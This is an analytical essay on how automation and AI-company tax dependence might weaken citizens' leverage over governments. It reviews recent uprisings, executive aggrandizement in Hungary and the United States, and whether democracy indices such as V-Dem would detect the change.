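Who protests may matter as much as how many people protest. In *Who Revolts?* (2019), Sirianne Dahlum, Carl Henrik Knutsen and Tore Wig recorded which social groups dominated about 200 campaigns against governments between 1900 and 2006. Democratisation was more likely after campaigns dominated by industrial workers or the urban middle classes, especially in fairly urbanised countries, and the result was more robust for workers. It was not more likely after campaigns dominated by peasants or soldiers.

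This is the most direct evidence that people's economic role gives them power over the state. Factory workers can stop production, already have colleagues and often unions to organise with, and can threaten to strike again if a new government breaks its promises. Soldiers can also remove a ruler, but they have less need to hand power to voters.

The study cannot separate these reasons. If the ability to stop production matters most, automation would weaken it as machines took over factories and ports. If organisation matters most, a union or another mass body might keep its influence after the jobs had gone. Other factors, such as higher levels of education, may also have made countries with many industrial workers more ready for democracy.

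### Four uprisings since 2024

| | Deaths | What the forces did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, 2024 | up to 1,400 | Police shot protesters; the army finally declined to | Prime minister fled, election in 2026 |
| Nepal, 2025 | more than 70 | Police shot protesters; the army took over the streets | Prime minister resigned, election in 2026 |
| Madagascar, 2025 | at least 22 | An army unit joined the protesters | A colonel became president |
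| Iran, 2025–26 | about 3,100 to 7,000 or more | Forces kept shooting | Government stayed in control |

In Bangladesh, students protested against a quota that reserved government jobs for descendants of veterans of the 1971 independence war. Police and ruling-party supporters attacked them, and the protests became a campaign against the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina. The UN human rights office estimated that as many as 1,400 people may have died, most of them shot by security forces. On the night before Hasina fled in August 2024, according to Reuters, the army chief and his generals decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. The UN's human rights chief later said that his office had warned the army that it could lose its well-paid role in UN peacekeeping. The army said it knew of no such warning.

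On 8 September 2025, police in Nepal killed 19 people protesting against corruption and a ban on social media platforms. The next day crowds burned the parliament building, and the prime minister, K. P. Sharma Oli, resigned. The army restored order and held talks with the protesters, and a former chief justice, Sushila Karki, led an interim government until an election the following March. Anisin's complaint about unarmed violence applies well to this campaign, which was not purely peaceful. It is hard to say whether the deaths, the fires or the army's caution brought Oli down.

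Soldiers changed sides most clearly in Madagascar, where young people had been protesting for two weeks about power and water cuts. On 11 October 2025, an army unit known as CAPSAT refused to shoot the protesters and joined them. The president, Andry Rajoelina, left the country, and CAPSAT's colonel, Michael Randrianirina, took power and promised elections within two years. The same unit had helped bring Rajoelina to power in 2009. The protesters probably succeeded by NAVCO's definition, since the president was gone within a year of the protests' peak. But they did not choose Randrianirina and had no sure way to remove him.

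Sudan showed the same weakness earlier. Chenoweth's essay cites the fall of Omar al-Bashir in 2019 as one of the movement's dramatic results, but generals seized full power in 2021 and a war between the army and a paramilitary force began in 2023. Soldiers' refusal can therefore let citizens remove a ruler without making the next one accountable to them.

In late December 2025, shopkeepers in Tehran began protesting over the collapse of Iran's currency, and the protests spread across the country. Security forces killed most of the victims on 8 and 9 January 2026, while the government cut off the internet. The government later acknowledged about 3,100 deaths, and HRANA, a monitoring group based in the United States, counted about 7,000 and was still checking others. No large unit appears to have changed sides, and the protests subsided with the government still in control. The death toll was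 far higher than in Bangladesh, which suggests that killing many people does not by itself turn the security forces against a government.

### Machines in place of willing people

A crackdown needs people to find organisers, block streets, use force and guard prisoners. Automation could change these tasks at different speeds, and it is furthest ahead in surveillance. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and 180,000 informants for a population of 16 million. Cameras, phone records and facial recognition software could now do much of what those informants did.

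Evidence from China suggests that digital surveillance affects how governments treat people. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu Xu, 2021) found that counties with more digital surveillance arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. *AI-tocracy* (Martin Beraja and colleagues, 2023) found that local unrest led authorities to buy more facial-recognition technology, and that unrest fell afterwards. Both results fit the idea that a government that can identify its opponents has less reason to keep everyone else content.

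Identifying protesters does not ensure that soldiers and police will shoot them. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew a great deal about the organisers of the Leipzig protests. But when about 70,000 people marched through the city on 9 October 1989, the some 8,000 police, soldiers and militia there held back. The East German government collapsed within months.

Unmanned weapons would further reduce a government's reliance on soldiers and police, but they still need people to run them. In 2011, the US Air Force said it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air for 24 hours. Small drones need far fewer. Police in the Indian state of Haryana used them to drop tear gas on protesting farmers in 2024. An operator still decides to release the gas, but does not have to face the crowd. If software let one operator direct 50 drones, a government would need few people willing to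 attack a crowd.

A rough measure of how much refusal a government can withstand is

Refusal margin = 1 − N ÷ F

F is the number of people the government could send against a protest, and N is the smallest number who could put it down. Suppose a government has 10,000 police officers and needs 6,000 to clear the capital. The margin, 1 − N/F, is 0.4, so the operation fails if more than 40% of the officers refuse. If machines reduce N to 600, the margin rises to 0.94, and the operation fails only if more than 94% refuse. The government could also select 600 officers for loyalty much more easily than 6,000. However, each of the 600 might be harder to replace, and a dozen engineers could stop the operation by shutting down the control system, whereas stopping it previously took more than 4,000 refusals.

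Researchers could estimate N from past crackdowns, since inquiries often establish how many officers were present and how large the crowd was. Leipzig had about one officer for every nine marchers, and the commanders were still not confident. If the number of officers per thousand protesters fell over time in crackdowns of similar size and severity, that would suggest that governments need fewer willing people. The comparison has to be within one country, because police forces in different countries differ greatly in weapons and training.

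Other signs can be observed without a crackdown. Budgets would show whether the share of security spending that goes on wages is falling while spending on drones and software rises. Procurement contracts, which Beraja and colleagues used for China, would show what local police were buying. Parliaments could require police to report how many armed or gas-carrying drones they own, how many each operator may control, and whether a person must approve every use of force. The approval requirement matters most for defection, because a person who must approve each use of force can also refuse.

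## How democracy indices detect a gradual concentration of power

An elected leader can gain a great deal of power by changing the law a little at a time, without sending police against a crowd. Political scientists call this executive aggrandizement. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) describes elected executives who weaken the checks on their power one by one, making it harder for the opposition to challenge them. Unlike a coup, the process is slow and leaves the same person in charge. A parliament, a freely elected official or voters in a referendum approve each change, so the leader can claim that voters wanted it.

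Coups against democracies have become much rarer since the 1960s, but Bermeo finds that executive aggrandizement, in which elected leaders gradually weaken the checks on their own power, has become more common. In Turkey, for example, a 2010 referendum let the president name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister more control over the council that supervises judges, and within six months more than 3,000 judges had lost their posts.

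### Hungary, one law at a time

In April 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 53% of the vote and just over two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament. That was enough to change the constitution without any other party's support.

| Year | What the government or its allies did | What it weakened |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Restricted the Constitutional Court's power to review budget and tax laws | Courts |
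| 2010 | Filled a new media regulator with the governing party's nominees | Press |
| 2011 | Passed a new constitution and election law with the governing party's votes | Parliament, elections |
| 2012 | Lowered judges' retirement age from 70 to 62, which opened senior posts | Courts |
| 2013 | Amended the constitution to annul the Constitutional Court's earlier rulings | Courts |
| 2018 | Moved more than 400 media outlets into one pro-government foundation | Press |

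Several of these rules would look unremarkable on their own. Many democracies have a retirement age for judges or an electoral system that favours the largest party. The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele called Hungary a "Frankenstate" because its government had combined rules that each exist in some healthy democracy. Their combined effect showed in 2014, when Fidesz's share of the vote fell to 45% but the party still won two-thirds of the seats.

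Gradual change also makes it harder to organise resistance. In *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (2021), Haggard and Kaufman study 16 cases and argue that piecemeal abuses divide and disorient oppositions. A lawyer may object to a change in judges' retirement age and a journalist to a change in the media regulator, but neither may think the other's concern is serious enough to protest over.

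Hungary's score on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index fell by 0.451 between 2009 and 2025. Nord and colleagues class the country as an electoral autocracy from 2018 onwards, meaning that its multiparty elections were not free and fair enough to count as democratic. Voters nevertheless removed Orbán in April 2026.

### From experts' answers to a score

V-Dem bases most of its scores on questionnaires that researchers and other specialists fill out every year about the country they know best. They usually answer on a scale from 0 to 4. One question asks how likely the legislature would be to investigate officials who had acted illegally. Typically, five or more experts answer each question independently.

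Some experts are stricter than others. Suppose that three people rate press freedom in two invented countries, and only the third knows both.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Second country | – | – | 2 | 2.00 |

The plain average puts the second country well below the first, although the only expert who rated both gave them the same score. V-Dem's statistical model would estimate that expert C is stricter than the others and place the two countries closer together. It also gives less weight to experts whose answers are often inconsistent with everyone else's. To make such comparisons possible, V-Dem asks some experts to score several countries and many to rate the same short descriptions of imaginary countries.

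For each question the model produces a best estimate and a range around it. V-Dem often reports the 68% interval, which has a 68% chance of containing the true value if the model is right. The interval is wider when few experts answer or when they disagree.

V-Dem then combines these estimates into indices that run from 0 to 1. The Electoral Democracy Index covers clean elections, the right to vote, whether elected officials hold power, freedom of association and freedom of expression. The Liberal Democracy Index adds checks on the executive and individual rights:

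Liberal Democracy Index = 0.25 × E + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E × L

L is the average of three scores: legislative constraints, judicial constraints, and equality before the law and individual liberties. E is the Electoral Democracy Index raised to the power 1.585, which lowers a score of 0.5 to 0.33 and leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. Because the last term multiplies E and L, good courts add less to the score of a country with poor elections. Raising L by 0.2 adds 0.14 to the index where E is 0.9 and 0.08 where E is 0.3.

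### Which check has weakened

A fall in the Liberal Democracy Index could come from rigged elections, obedient judges or a frightened press. Anna Lührmann, Kyle Marquardt and Valeriya Mechkova, in *Constraining Governments* (2020), used V-Dem's data to build separate indices of three kinds of accountability. Vertical accountability works through elections and political parties. Horizontal accountability comes from other parts of the state, such as courts, parliaments, auditors and prosecutors. Diagonal accountability comes from journalists and civil society groups, who can expose wrongdoing and mobilise people but cannot themselves dismiss a minister.

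In Hungary, the government weakened the courts and the media regulator before voters first used the new election rules in 2014. That order is typical of aggrandizement, so a fall in horizontal or diagonal accountability can give early warning while elections still look normal. Citizens in such a country can still vote the government out, but they learn less about what it has done, and fewer institutions can stop it between elections.

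A strong legislature does not always protect democracy. Peru has had seven presidents since its democratic decline began in 2021, and voters directly elected only one of them. Nord and colleagues report that some scholars blame the decline on an overbearing congress rather than the president. An observer who looked only at the checks on Peru's executive could mistake a congress that was seizing power for one that was doing its job.

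The three indices help diagnose a decline but are not independent evidence of it, because they draw on many of the same expert answers as the Liberal Democracy Index.

### When a slow decline counts as an episode

Scores move a little every year, partly by chance, so Nord and colleagues use a rule to decide when a country is really becoming less democratic. They look for a fall of more than 0.01 in the Electoral Democracy Index within one year. If such falls add up to more than 0.1 over several years, they call the whole period, starting with the first fall, an episode of autocratization.

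Suppose one country's index starts at 0.80 and falls by 0.03 a year. After four years it has lost 0.12, and the rule identifies an episode that began in the first year. A second country that starts at the same level but loses only 0.008 a year would lose 0.16 in 20 years without an episode starting, because no single year's fall is large enough. The threshold prevents false alarms, but a government could in theory stay below it by concentrating power slowly.

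Real cases have taken a long time to qualify. The ten countries that joined the list with the 2025 data include Croatia, whose episode began in 2012, and Cambodia, whose began in 2015. Nord and colleagues also publish a watchlist of countries that have lost at least 0.075 and a longer list of those that have lost at least 0.05. The longer list had 24 countries, and its lower threshold makes it more useful as an early warning but also more likely to include countries where little has changed.

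In a commentary printed with the report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators call the start and end dates of episodes arbitrary in many respects. They prefer to compare every country over the same fixed period. This avoids having to date episodes, but a ten-year comparison can miss a decline that has just begun.

### The United States in 2025

The United States had the largest fall of any country in 2025. Its Liberal Democracy Index dropped from 0.75 to 0.57, and its world rank from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. Its Electoral Democracy Index dropped from 0.84 to 0.74. V-Dem counts only 36 larger one-year falls in the Liberal Democracy Index since 1789, among more than 25,000 yearly scores. The largest was in the Netherlands in 1940, the year of the German invasion.

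| United States, 0 to 1 | Before | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative constraints on the executive | 0.86 (2024) | 0.61 |
| Judicial constraints on the executive | 0.90 (2024) | 0.84 |
| Equality before the law and individual liberties | 0.94 (2023) | 0.82 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 (2023) | 0.73 |
| Freedom of association | 0.94 (2024) | 0.91 |

Putting these figures into the formula suggests that two changes contributed about equally to the decline. The Liberal Democracy Index would have fallen to about 0.67 if only the checks and rights in L had weakened, and to about 0.66 if only the Electoral Democracy Index had fallen. Most of the fall in the Electoral Democracy Index came from reduced freedom of expression rather than from changes in the conduct of voting.

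Executive oversight fell more than any other indicator, from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025 on the 0 to 4 scale. Nord and colleagues describe this as oversight by Congress, but the indicator covers oversight by other bodies, such as auditors and prosecutors. The likelihood that Congress would investigate the executive fell from 3.7 to 2.3. Both drops correspond to verifiable events. President Trump dismissed the inspectors general of at least 17 agencies, who audit and investigate government from within. His administration cancelled or redirected money that Congress had approved. He signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all on minor matters.

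*Losing Liberal Democracy* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) quotes an interview in which V-Dem's founder, Staffan Lindberg, said that a similar loss took Orbán about four years and the leaders of Turkey and India about ten. Nord and colleagues note that, since 2000, only five military coups and the Tunisian president's seizure of power have caused larger one-year falls. This comparison overstates the similarity to coups, because a country that scores 0.15 before a coup cannot lose 0.18. The United States started from a higher score, and it kept its elected president, its opposition parties and its election calendar.

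The 68% interval for the Liberal Democracy Index in 2025 is 0.51 to 0.62. Doubling its width gives a rough 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.68, which is still below the 2024 score. For the Electoral Democracy Index, the 68% interval is 0.69 to 0.79, and doubling its width gives 0.64 to 0.84, which just reaches the 2024 score. These intervals are strong evidence that V-Dem's experts saw weaker checks on the president, and somewhat less strong evidence of a fall in electoral democracy, though the 2024 scores are uncertain too.

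### Why the election scores could not move

V-Dem asks experts about matters such as fraud and voter intimidation only in years with a national election. The United States had none in 2025, so its scores on these questions carried over from the 2024 election, which Nord and colleagues call free and fair. This limited how far both indices could fall and would have delayed any rise too. A country that votes every five years could rig its electoral boundaries just after one election and keep its old scores on these questions until the next.

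V-Dem had not published scores for 2026 at the time of writing. Its figures describe each country as it was on 31 December, so the 2025 data do not cover immigration officers' fatal shootings of two people in Minnesota in early 2026 or the Supreme Court's ruling against Trump's tariffs that February. After the ruling, Trump imposed a new 10% tariff under a different law. Experts could reasonably interpret the tariff episode as a sign either that the courts still constrain the president or that he can get around them.

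The 2026 scores will cover the November midterm elections, and the experts will consider how officials ran the vote as well as how competitive it was. According to V-Dem's announcement of the report, the United States will fall further if the election indicators decline. The published figures imply a score of roughly 0.9 for clean elections in 2024. If that dropped to 0.7 and nothing else changed, the Liberal Democracy Index would fall by about another 0.07. The new Congress sits from January 2027, so any change the elections bring to congressional oversight would first affect the scores V-Dem publishes in 2028.

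### Have the experts grown gloomier?

V-Dem's model corrects for an expert who is always stricter than the others, but not for a change of mood that all the experts share. Suppose five experts gave a country's press a 3 in 2015. After ten years of reading about the death of democracy, they give it a 2 in 2025, although the press is no less free. Because the experts agree with one another, the model cannot detect the error, and it reports a decline with a narrow uncertainty interval.

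Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, look at facts that take less judgement to establish than experts' scores do, such as how well incumbents do in elections, the formal limits on executives, and attacks on journalists. These facts show little sign of a global decline in democracy over the past decade, while the experts' scores do show one. Little and Meng consider two explanations for the gap. Experts may have become more pessimistic, or leaders may have switched to subtler methods that counts do not capture. They accept that democracy might be declining only in ways that take judgement to detect, but find that existing evidence does not justify claiming that it is.

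Hungary is a good test of the second explanation. Fidesz won 53% of the vote in 2010, 45% in 2014, 49% in 2018 and 54% in 2022, so its vote share doesn't reveal any change in the political system. Hungary had no prime ministerial term limits to abolish, and the pressure on its journalists was mainly financial and legal. A researcher who relied on these counts would have missed one of the clearest cases of aggrandizement in Europe. Seat counts would have been more informative than vote shares, because the party kept its two-thirds majority in 2014 after losing eight points. Countable measures can therefore detect some of these changes if researchers choose them to match the way a government is concentrating power.

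V-Dem researchers replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), disputing that countable facts are a neutral way to check experts and doubting that experts have raised their standards. Gorokhovskaia answered for Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties, in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (2024). She rejects Little and Meng's suggestion that alarm in the American media might influence coders, many of whom live in the United States, and attributes the different results to the wider range of conditions that Freedom House assesses.

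The most useful evidence combines expert scores with observable facts. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), by Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, trained a model to predict three democracy indices from observable facts. If countries with a certain mix of election results and institutions usually scored 0.4 in the past, the model gives 0.4 to a country with the same mix today, regardless of the experts' current mood. The predicted scores still decline, but later and less than some of the original indices, and Freedom House's scores fit the observable facts worst. The average level of democracy has either held steady or declined modestly. John Gerring is one of V-Dem's principal investigators, so this finding goes against his own stake in expert scores. Like plain counting, however, the method may miss new tactics, because the model was trained on old ones.

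V-Dem's data for 2025 also provide some evidence against a general rise in pessimism among the experts who score countries. On the Liberal Democracy Index, 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change that year, and the global average slipped only from 0.374 to 0.372. V-Dem reported clear improvements in Mauritius, South Korea and Sri Lanka while the United States fell. If the experts had simply become gloomier, they would probably have marked down more countries at once. But a slow drift toward pessimism over ten years could still fall within the yearly margins of error, and the experts who score the United States might share a dislike of its president.

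Much of the apparent size of the global decline comes from how people summarise the scores. Nord and colleagues report that democracy for the average person in the world is back to its 1978 level. This average weights countries by population, so India counts for about a thousand times as much as Mauritius. If every country counts equally, democracy is back to its 1995 level. In a commentary, the principal investigators say that some of the report's conclusions about the extent of the decline are overstated. Little and Meng, in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), write that all sides agree that some countries are losing democracy. The dispute is mainly about the world average and matters much less for a country like Hungary, where the laws themselves are on record.

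Dated records of such laws and dismissals are a third kind of evidence. An evidence brief from Democratic Erosion (2024) recommends expert scores and countable data for comparing countries over time, and records of events for following how erosion and resistance unfold. Readers can check a list of events line by line, unlike an expert's score. But the list is harder to turn into a number, because someone has to decide whether dismissing 17 auditors outweighs losing one court case.

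### Other indices

Three other projects use different experts and timetables.

| | Who gives the scores | Countries covered | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem | Usually five or more outside experts per question | 179 | Yearly |
| Freedom House | Analysts, with advisers who review their scores | Nearly all | Yearly |
| Bertelsmann index | One country expert, reviewed by a second | 137 | Every two years |
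| Bright Line Watch | Several hundred political scientists | United States | Several times a year |

Freedom House adds up points for political rights and civil liberties to give each country a score out of 100. It lowered the US score from 94 for 2010 to 84 for 2024, before Trump's second term began. It does not publish a margin of error, so readers cannot tell whether a change of one or two points is meaningful. V-Dem's uncertainty intervals are an advantage here, though they do not account for any bias its experts share.

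The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, publishes an index that scores developing and formerly communist countries from 1 to 10. *Repression meets resistance* (Donner, Hartmann and Plate, 2026) presents the latest edition, which covers the two years to January 2025. The index scores the separation of powers separately, and this score is the closest match to what aggrandizement weakens. Since 2006, it has fallen by at least three points in 24 countries, one in five of those covered for the whole period. Niger lost seven points, mostly because of a coup, while Hungary lost six without a coup. The index excludes long-established rich democracies such as the United States, so it would not detect aggrandizement in the countries where AI companies are largest.

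Bright Line Watch, a group of American political scientists, publishes ratings much faster than V-Dem. It asks colleagues to rate American democracy from 0 to 100, and their average rating fell from 67 in November 2024 to 55 in February 2025, a few weeks after Trump took office. V-Dem published its scores for 2025 more than a year after that survey. But opinions formed within weeks may reflect alarm about announcements that courts later block. Most respondents are also American academics, and the administration was putting their universities under pressure, so they were not detached observers.

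Agreement between the projects is some evidence that they are right, but less than it seems, because their experts read much of the same news and research. The projects disagree more about how to classify a country than about whether it is becoming more or less democratic. In V-Dem's data, Serbia is an autocracy from 2014, whereas the Bertelsmann index moved it into that category only in its 2026 edition. Both had recorded a long decline, but Serbia crossed their thresholds about ten years apart.

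The two teams have a better reason to disagree about Bangladesh. Nord and colleagues downgraded it to a closed autocracy in 2025, presumably because the interim government formed after the 2024 uprising was unelected. Donner and colleagues list it among countries whose governance was improving. The first team gave more weight to whether voters had chosen the government, and the second to how the government used its power.

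## Would the indices notice if nobody seized power?

Scores for Hungary and the United States fell because of specific acts, such as a parliament changing the rules for judges or a president dismissing inspectors general. Automation could weaken citizens' leverage without any such act to record. An invented country, Westland, can show whether the answers to V-Dem's questions would change in that case.

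Westland starts as a typical rich democracy. Of every 100 crowns its government collects, 60 depend on people's wages, 5 come from the profits of three AI companies and 35 come from other sources. Fifteen years later, only 25 crowns depend on wages and the three companies pay 40. The police force has shrunk, and drones and software let it clear the capital of protesters with far fewer officers, which raises the refusal margin from 0.4 to 0.85. The constitution has not changed. Elections are clean, judges rule against ministers, and newspapers criticise the government and the companies.

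### The questions experts answer

*V-Dem Codebook v15* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2025) sets out the questions behind V-Dem's scores. V-Dem's 2025 and 2026 datasets both list 531 indicators, so the questions have probably changed little since.

One question is about the central government's main source of money. A state scores 1 if it relies mainly on loans and foreign aid, 2 if it relies on assets it controls, such as oil or public monopolies, 3 if it mostly taxes land and trade, and 4, the top score, if it mostly taxes sales, income, company profits and capital. Westland would score 4 in every year, because a tax on a nurse's wages and a tax on an AI company's profits are in the same category. If the government nationalised the three companies and relied mainly on their earnings, the score would drop to 2. The score could therefore show a shift to a state-owned AI industry but not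 to a heavily taxed private one.

| V-Dem question | Start | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of state revenue (0–4) | 4 | 4 |
| Freedom from other states' control at home (0–2) | 2 | 2 |
| Range of groups consulted on policy (0–5) | 5 | 5, perhaps 4 |
| Welfare for everyone or only the poor (0–5) | 4 | 4 |
| Share of armed forces on a salary (0–4) | 4 | 4 |
| Chance that the legislature would investigate the executive (0–4) | 4 | 4 |
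| Power by socioeconomic position (0–4) | 3 | 3, perhaps 2 |
| Engagement in independent trade unions | Moderate | Lower |

The scores in the table are guesses about how careful experts would answer, and most of them don't change. The question about other states' control excludes pressure from international markets and transnational corporations, so it would not cover a company's threat to leave. A question on corruption in the legislature counts favours that members do for companies in return for later jobs, but it would not cover a minister who drops a tax because the largest taxpayer might leave, with no bribe or job in return.

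The consultation question measures how many kinds of people the government hears from, so a government that invited everyone but followed only the three companies' advice could still score 5. To get that score, a government also needs to consult only the "politically relevant" sectors. If unions lost their importance as jobs disappeared, experts might see no reason to lower the score when ministers stopped inviting unions.

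V-Dem has no question about how many police officers a government needs. It measures what share of the armed forces are salaried employees, which stays the same when a force shrinks. It also covers whether the state tortures or kills its opponents, but Westland's police do neither, so those scores would change only if the state used force.

V-Dem's use of median income causes a subtler problem. V-Dem asks how well disadvantaged groups are represented in the legislature, and it counts a group as disadvantaged if its average income is well below the national median. If nine-tenths of the population lived on the same government payment, that payment would be the median, so none of them would count as disadvantaged, however little say they had.

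### The questions closest to leverage

Two parts of the questionnaire could detect the change in Westland. One measures how far wealth and income translate into political power. A country scores 3 if the wealthy have more power but people on average incomes have almost as much influence, and 2 if other people have influence only on issues that matter less to the wealthy. The description for a score of 2 is close to what we would expect from the argument about automation.

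Experts would find it hard to answer, though. Coppedge and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe political power directly, and they tell experts to infer it from signs such as participation, representation and influence on decisions. Gilens and Enns had 1,779 survey questions to work from and still disagreed about much the same thing in the United States. An expert on Westland would probably have only a general impression, which could depend on what she had read recently.

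In the other part, experts identify the groups the regime relies on to stay in power. V-Dem defines a regime as the rules for choosing leaders and keeping them in office, not the government of the day. Experts tick a group if the regime would be much more likely to fall without its support. The options include business elites, the military, the state bureaucracy, and urban working classes with their unions. In another question, experts identify the group with the most power to affect the regime's survival, whichever side it takes.

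These answers could show a gradual change, because a group's score is roughly the share of experts who tick it. If four out of five experts ticked the working classes at the start and two out of five did so later, the score would drop from about 0.8 to 0.4. However, the codebook gives these answers only up to 2023, whereas most others run to 2024. Another question covers the size of the supporting groups, but its top category is anything above 30% of adults, so a fall from 90% to 40% would leave that score unchanged.

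### The egalitarian index

None of these questions feeds into the Liberal Democracy Index, so Westland's score on it would stay the same. V-Dem publishes four other main indices, and the Egalitarian Democracy Index has the best chance of moving. Its formula is the one for the Liberal Democracy Index with a different second part:

Egalitarian Democracy Index = 0.25 × E + 0.25 × G + 0.5 × E × G

E is again the Electoral Democracy Index raised to the power 1.585. G is the average of three scores for equal protection of civil liberties, equal access to power, and equal distribution of resources such as schooling and health care.

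Suppose Westland's Electoral Democracy Index and all three parts of G are 0.9, which gives an egalitarian score of 0.82. If the score for equal access to power dropped to 0.6, the egalitarian score would fall to 0.75. If the score for resources also dropped to 0.6, it would fall to 0.68. Equal access also covers gender and social groups such as ethnic minorities, so the wealthy would have to gain a lot of power to lower it that much.

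The resources score is relevant to Drago and Laine's prediction that states will stop investing in people, but it would be slow to show such a change. Following the codebook, experts judge whether welfare programmes serve everyone or only the poor, not how large the programmes are. A government could halve every universal benefit and keep its score until the programmes became extremely limited. The questions on schools and health care are more useful. Westland would lose a point on education once at least 5% of children received schooling so poor that it probably undermined their ability to exercise their rights as adults.

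Even a clear fall in the egalitarian index might attract little attention. Nord and colleagues centre their yearly report on the Liberal Democracy Index and use the Electoral Democracy Index to identify countries that are becoming less democratic.

### Ireland after 2008

Ireland offers a partial test on real data. Its ten largest corporate taxpayers paid about a third of corporation tax in 2008 and almost 60% in 2024. Over that period, Ireland's score on the Liberal Democracy Index stayed at about 0.8, more than twice the world average. Nord and colleagues added Croatia, Italy, Slovakia, Slovenia and the UK to their list of autocratizing countries in the 2025 data, but not Ireland. As in Westland, the question about state revenue could not have captured this growing concentration of corporation tax.

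The comparison shows that a country's company taxes can become far more concentrated over about fifteen years without visibly affecting its headline democracy score. It is weak evidence for anything more, partly because steady scores are common. V-Dem reports that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015.

The steady score has at least three possible explanations. The index may have missed a real loss of leverage, or there may have been no loss. Dependence on a few companies may also have been too weak to cause one, because taxes on work still raised far more than the largest companies paid. Ireland did not automate its police either. It is a good example of dependence on a few companies, but not of a state that has stopped needing its workers.

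Other events would complicate the comparison even if the scores had moved. Ireland took a bailout from the EU and the IMF in 2010, and until 2013 its lenders had a large say in its budgets. Later, assemblies of randomly chosen citizens discussed same-sex marriage and abortion before referendums on both. Experts may have raised Ireland's scores for consultation and public debate because of these assemblies, and the increase could hide a decline in ordinary people's influence on tax policy.

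A fairer test would set aside the headline index and follow Ireland's scores for power by socioeconomic position and range of consultation from 2000 onwards. It would compare them with the scores of similar democracies whose company taxes did not become so concentrated. All the scores would have to come from one edition of the data. V-Dem warns in *Download the data* (2026) that comparing index values from different editions can mislead, because experts join, leave and change their earlier answers.

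### Why a change can go unrecorded

The simplest reason the indices would miss a loss of citizens' leverage is that nobody asks about it. V-Dem's researchers set out to measure democracy, and no common definition of democracy includes the share of revenue that depends on wages, so adding more experts or a better statistical model would not help.

Experts also score what institutions do, and that behavior can stay the same when the reasons for it change. Under the codebook, they judge civil liberties by actual practice instead of the law, so a police force that refrains from shooting because its officers would refuse gets the same score as one that refrains because the minister is humane. If machines later replace the officers, the score will depend entirely on the minister's decisions.

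V-Dem asks some hypothetical questions, such as the one about legislative investigations. A similar question could ask how likely the government would be to give in if most wage earners stopped work for a month. Experts would disagree considerably, but the spread of their answers would be informative.

The last reason is delay. The preferred model of Prichard and colleagues implies that a lasting change in reliance on taxes takes years to have most of its effect on democracy scores. V-Dem's experts may revise their answers for past years when they learn more, so an edition published in 2045 might show that Westland's decline began in 2030, although editions published at the time showed no decline. This revision would come too late to warn Westland's citizens at the time.

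Event datasets have a similar weakness. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *Democratic Erosion Event Dataset and Autocratic Consolidation Event Dataset* (2025) consists of dated events, each with an actor and a target. A shift in tax receipts over fifteen years has no single date or responsible actor, so it would probably not be included.

### The case for leaving dependence out

An unchanged index might be correct. If Westland's voters can still remove their government, and its policies still follow what they want, it isn't obvious that they have lost anything. British pensioners won back their winter fuel payments although few of them pay more to the state than they receive. They needed votes to do this, and everyone in Westland can still vote.

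A government's need for its people can also hurt them. East Germany needed its workers so badly that in 1961 it built a wall to stop them leaving. Slave owners depended completely on the people they enslaved. The Gulf economies would stop without foreign workers, who still have almost no power. In many of these cases, the right to leave, organise or vote protected people or would have done so, and V-Dem already measures such rights.

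Researchers also have a good scientific reason to keep dependence out of a democracy index. Dependence may be a cause of democracy, and testing that requires measuring the two separately. If V-Dem lowered a country's score whenever it relied less on taxes from wages, Norway would count as less democratic because it has oil. Researchers could no longer use the index to test whether oil weakens democracy, because the answer would be built into the measure.

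In their best reply, pessimists accept all of this. They argue that a government's dependence on its citizens is a safeguard for when it wants to ignore an election or a court. Like fire insurance, the safeguard can lapse without any visible effect until it is needed. An index of present practice would then be accurate every year and still give no warning. This reply is hard to refute because steady scores can never count against it, so pessimists need to add a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

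### Evidence that would separate the two views

One such prediction concerns stable democracies that receive a windfall. If governments' dependence on citizens matters, these countries' scores should eventually fall behind those of similar democracies without a windfall. Scores for how power is distributed by socioeconomic position and for schools and health care should fall first, and scores for courts and elections later. If dependence does not matter, the two groups' scores should stay close for decades.

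Studies that find no average effect of oil on existing democracies support the optimists, but most of those democracies, like Norway, kept taxing their workers. The most useful cases would be democracies where oil revenue replaced wage taxes instead of adding to them, but there are very few.

Guyana may become a test case. It began pumping oil in December 2019, and oil money now pays for a large part of its budget. But in March 2020, before much of that money had arrived, its government lost an election and refused for five months to accept defeat. Any later change in Guyana's scores could reflect that crisis or the recovery from it, rather than the oil money.

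Small effects would be hard to detect in any single country. V-Dem's 68% interval for the US Liberal Democracy Index in 2025 extends about 0.05 on either side of the estimate, so a fall of 0.03 would be within that interval. Averaging over 30 similar countries would reduce the error to about 0.01 if their errors were independent, but nobody could find 30 stable democracies with large windfalls.

Researchers could study taxes instead of oil. The Quality of Government (QoG) Institute's data series *Taxes on Income, Profits, and Capital Gains* covers up to 181 countries between 1980 and 2023. Its source also separates taxes on individuals from taxes on corporations, which V-Dem's revenue question does not. Researchers could track the index scores of democracies where corporate taxes grew fastest relative to individual taxes.

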